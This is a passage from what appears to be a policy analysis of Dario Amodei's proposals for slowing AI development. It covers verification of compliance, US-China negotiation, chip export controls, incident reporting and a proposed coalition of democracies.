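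Counting chips would also do little to check compliance with Amodei's proposed rules. An inspector could see that a data center was busy, but not whether a company had waited 60 days before using a new model for research, or tested it properly. Amodei therefore calls evaluators inside companies the key to checking any promise to slow down. But China would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit's findings, and American companies would not want Chinese inspectors reading their code. An agreement would need either evaluators whom both sides trusted or technical checks that show whether companies comply without revealing much else.

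Both methods depend on national law, because a government needs legal power to make companies register their chips or admit an inspector. A government could start requiring this before any treaty exists. IFP also recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now.

### Do the warnings help?

Insiders' warnings may make agreement easier by convincing both governments that the danger is shared. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' September meeting. The two governments then agreed on the incident channel. The warnings probably added some urgency, but they don't fully explain the agreement, because the governments had already discussed AI in May.

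The same warnings can also look like a tactic to hold China back, especially when they come from Amodei, who supports chip controls. In a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser wrote that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but acknowledged that the study did not cover political leaders.

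Shultz (2026) adds in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China are not worried about losing control of AI. Xi's call for human control supports Shultz on this point, though it is little evidence of how carefully Chinese companies work.

Evidence from China's own models would be more persuasive in China than an essay by an American executive. Singer thinks China's rejection of a slowdown reflects its rivalry with the United States more than a permanent position, and that it may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own systems. Incident reporting would also help, because it would give each government examples that did not come from its rival.

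### Amodei's view of China

In January 2026 Amodei said he did not see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, because the technology is too valuable to their economies and armies and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a deal. Anthropic took a similarly competitive line in a 2026 paper on what AI leadership might look like in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

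His September plan still included trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Until that succeeded, he wanted the American slowdown to be "limited by the lead" over China, a phrase Shultz quotes. He argued that if American companies slowed down more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and China could dominate democracies militarily. He told CBS News that the two countries could probably agree to ban using AI to make biological weapons.

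This change is smaller than it seems. A country that refuses to stop might still accept a slower pace or a ban on one especially dangerous use. In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He praised the new incident channel and asked the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

By his own numbers, China's cooperation is more important than its place at the end of his plan suggests. He hopes to gain an extra year or two, but the American lead has averaged about seven months, so slowing down within that lead would leave him 5 to 17 months short. Chip controls might lengthen the lead. Otherwise, the remaining time would have to come from an agreement with China.

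Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never agree to a slowdown that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Chip controls are an obvious tool for this, because the United States could offer to relax them if China accepted limits and tighten them if it refused. Amodei's position leaves less room for such a bargain, because he would keep the controls even while the two countries cooperate.

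The controls also have a drawback for verification, because they give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, and inspectors can track chips more easily when only a few companies make them. If China eventually makes enough advanced chips for itself, the United States will lose much of its bargaining power, and any agreement will depend more on inspections inside China.

The Toda Peace Institute objects to Amodei's preference for starting with a coalition of democracies, because a biological weapon or an AI system out of control would not stop at the coalition's borders. This is a strong objection to a coalition that never admits anyone else. But a coalition could start by testing inspection methods on its own members' companies, then show China that the methods work. Its members would need the power to inspect those companies, and federal law does not yet give the US government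 that power.
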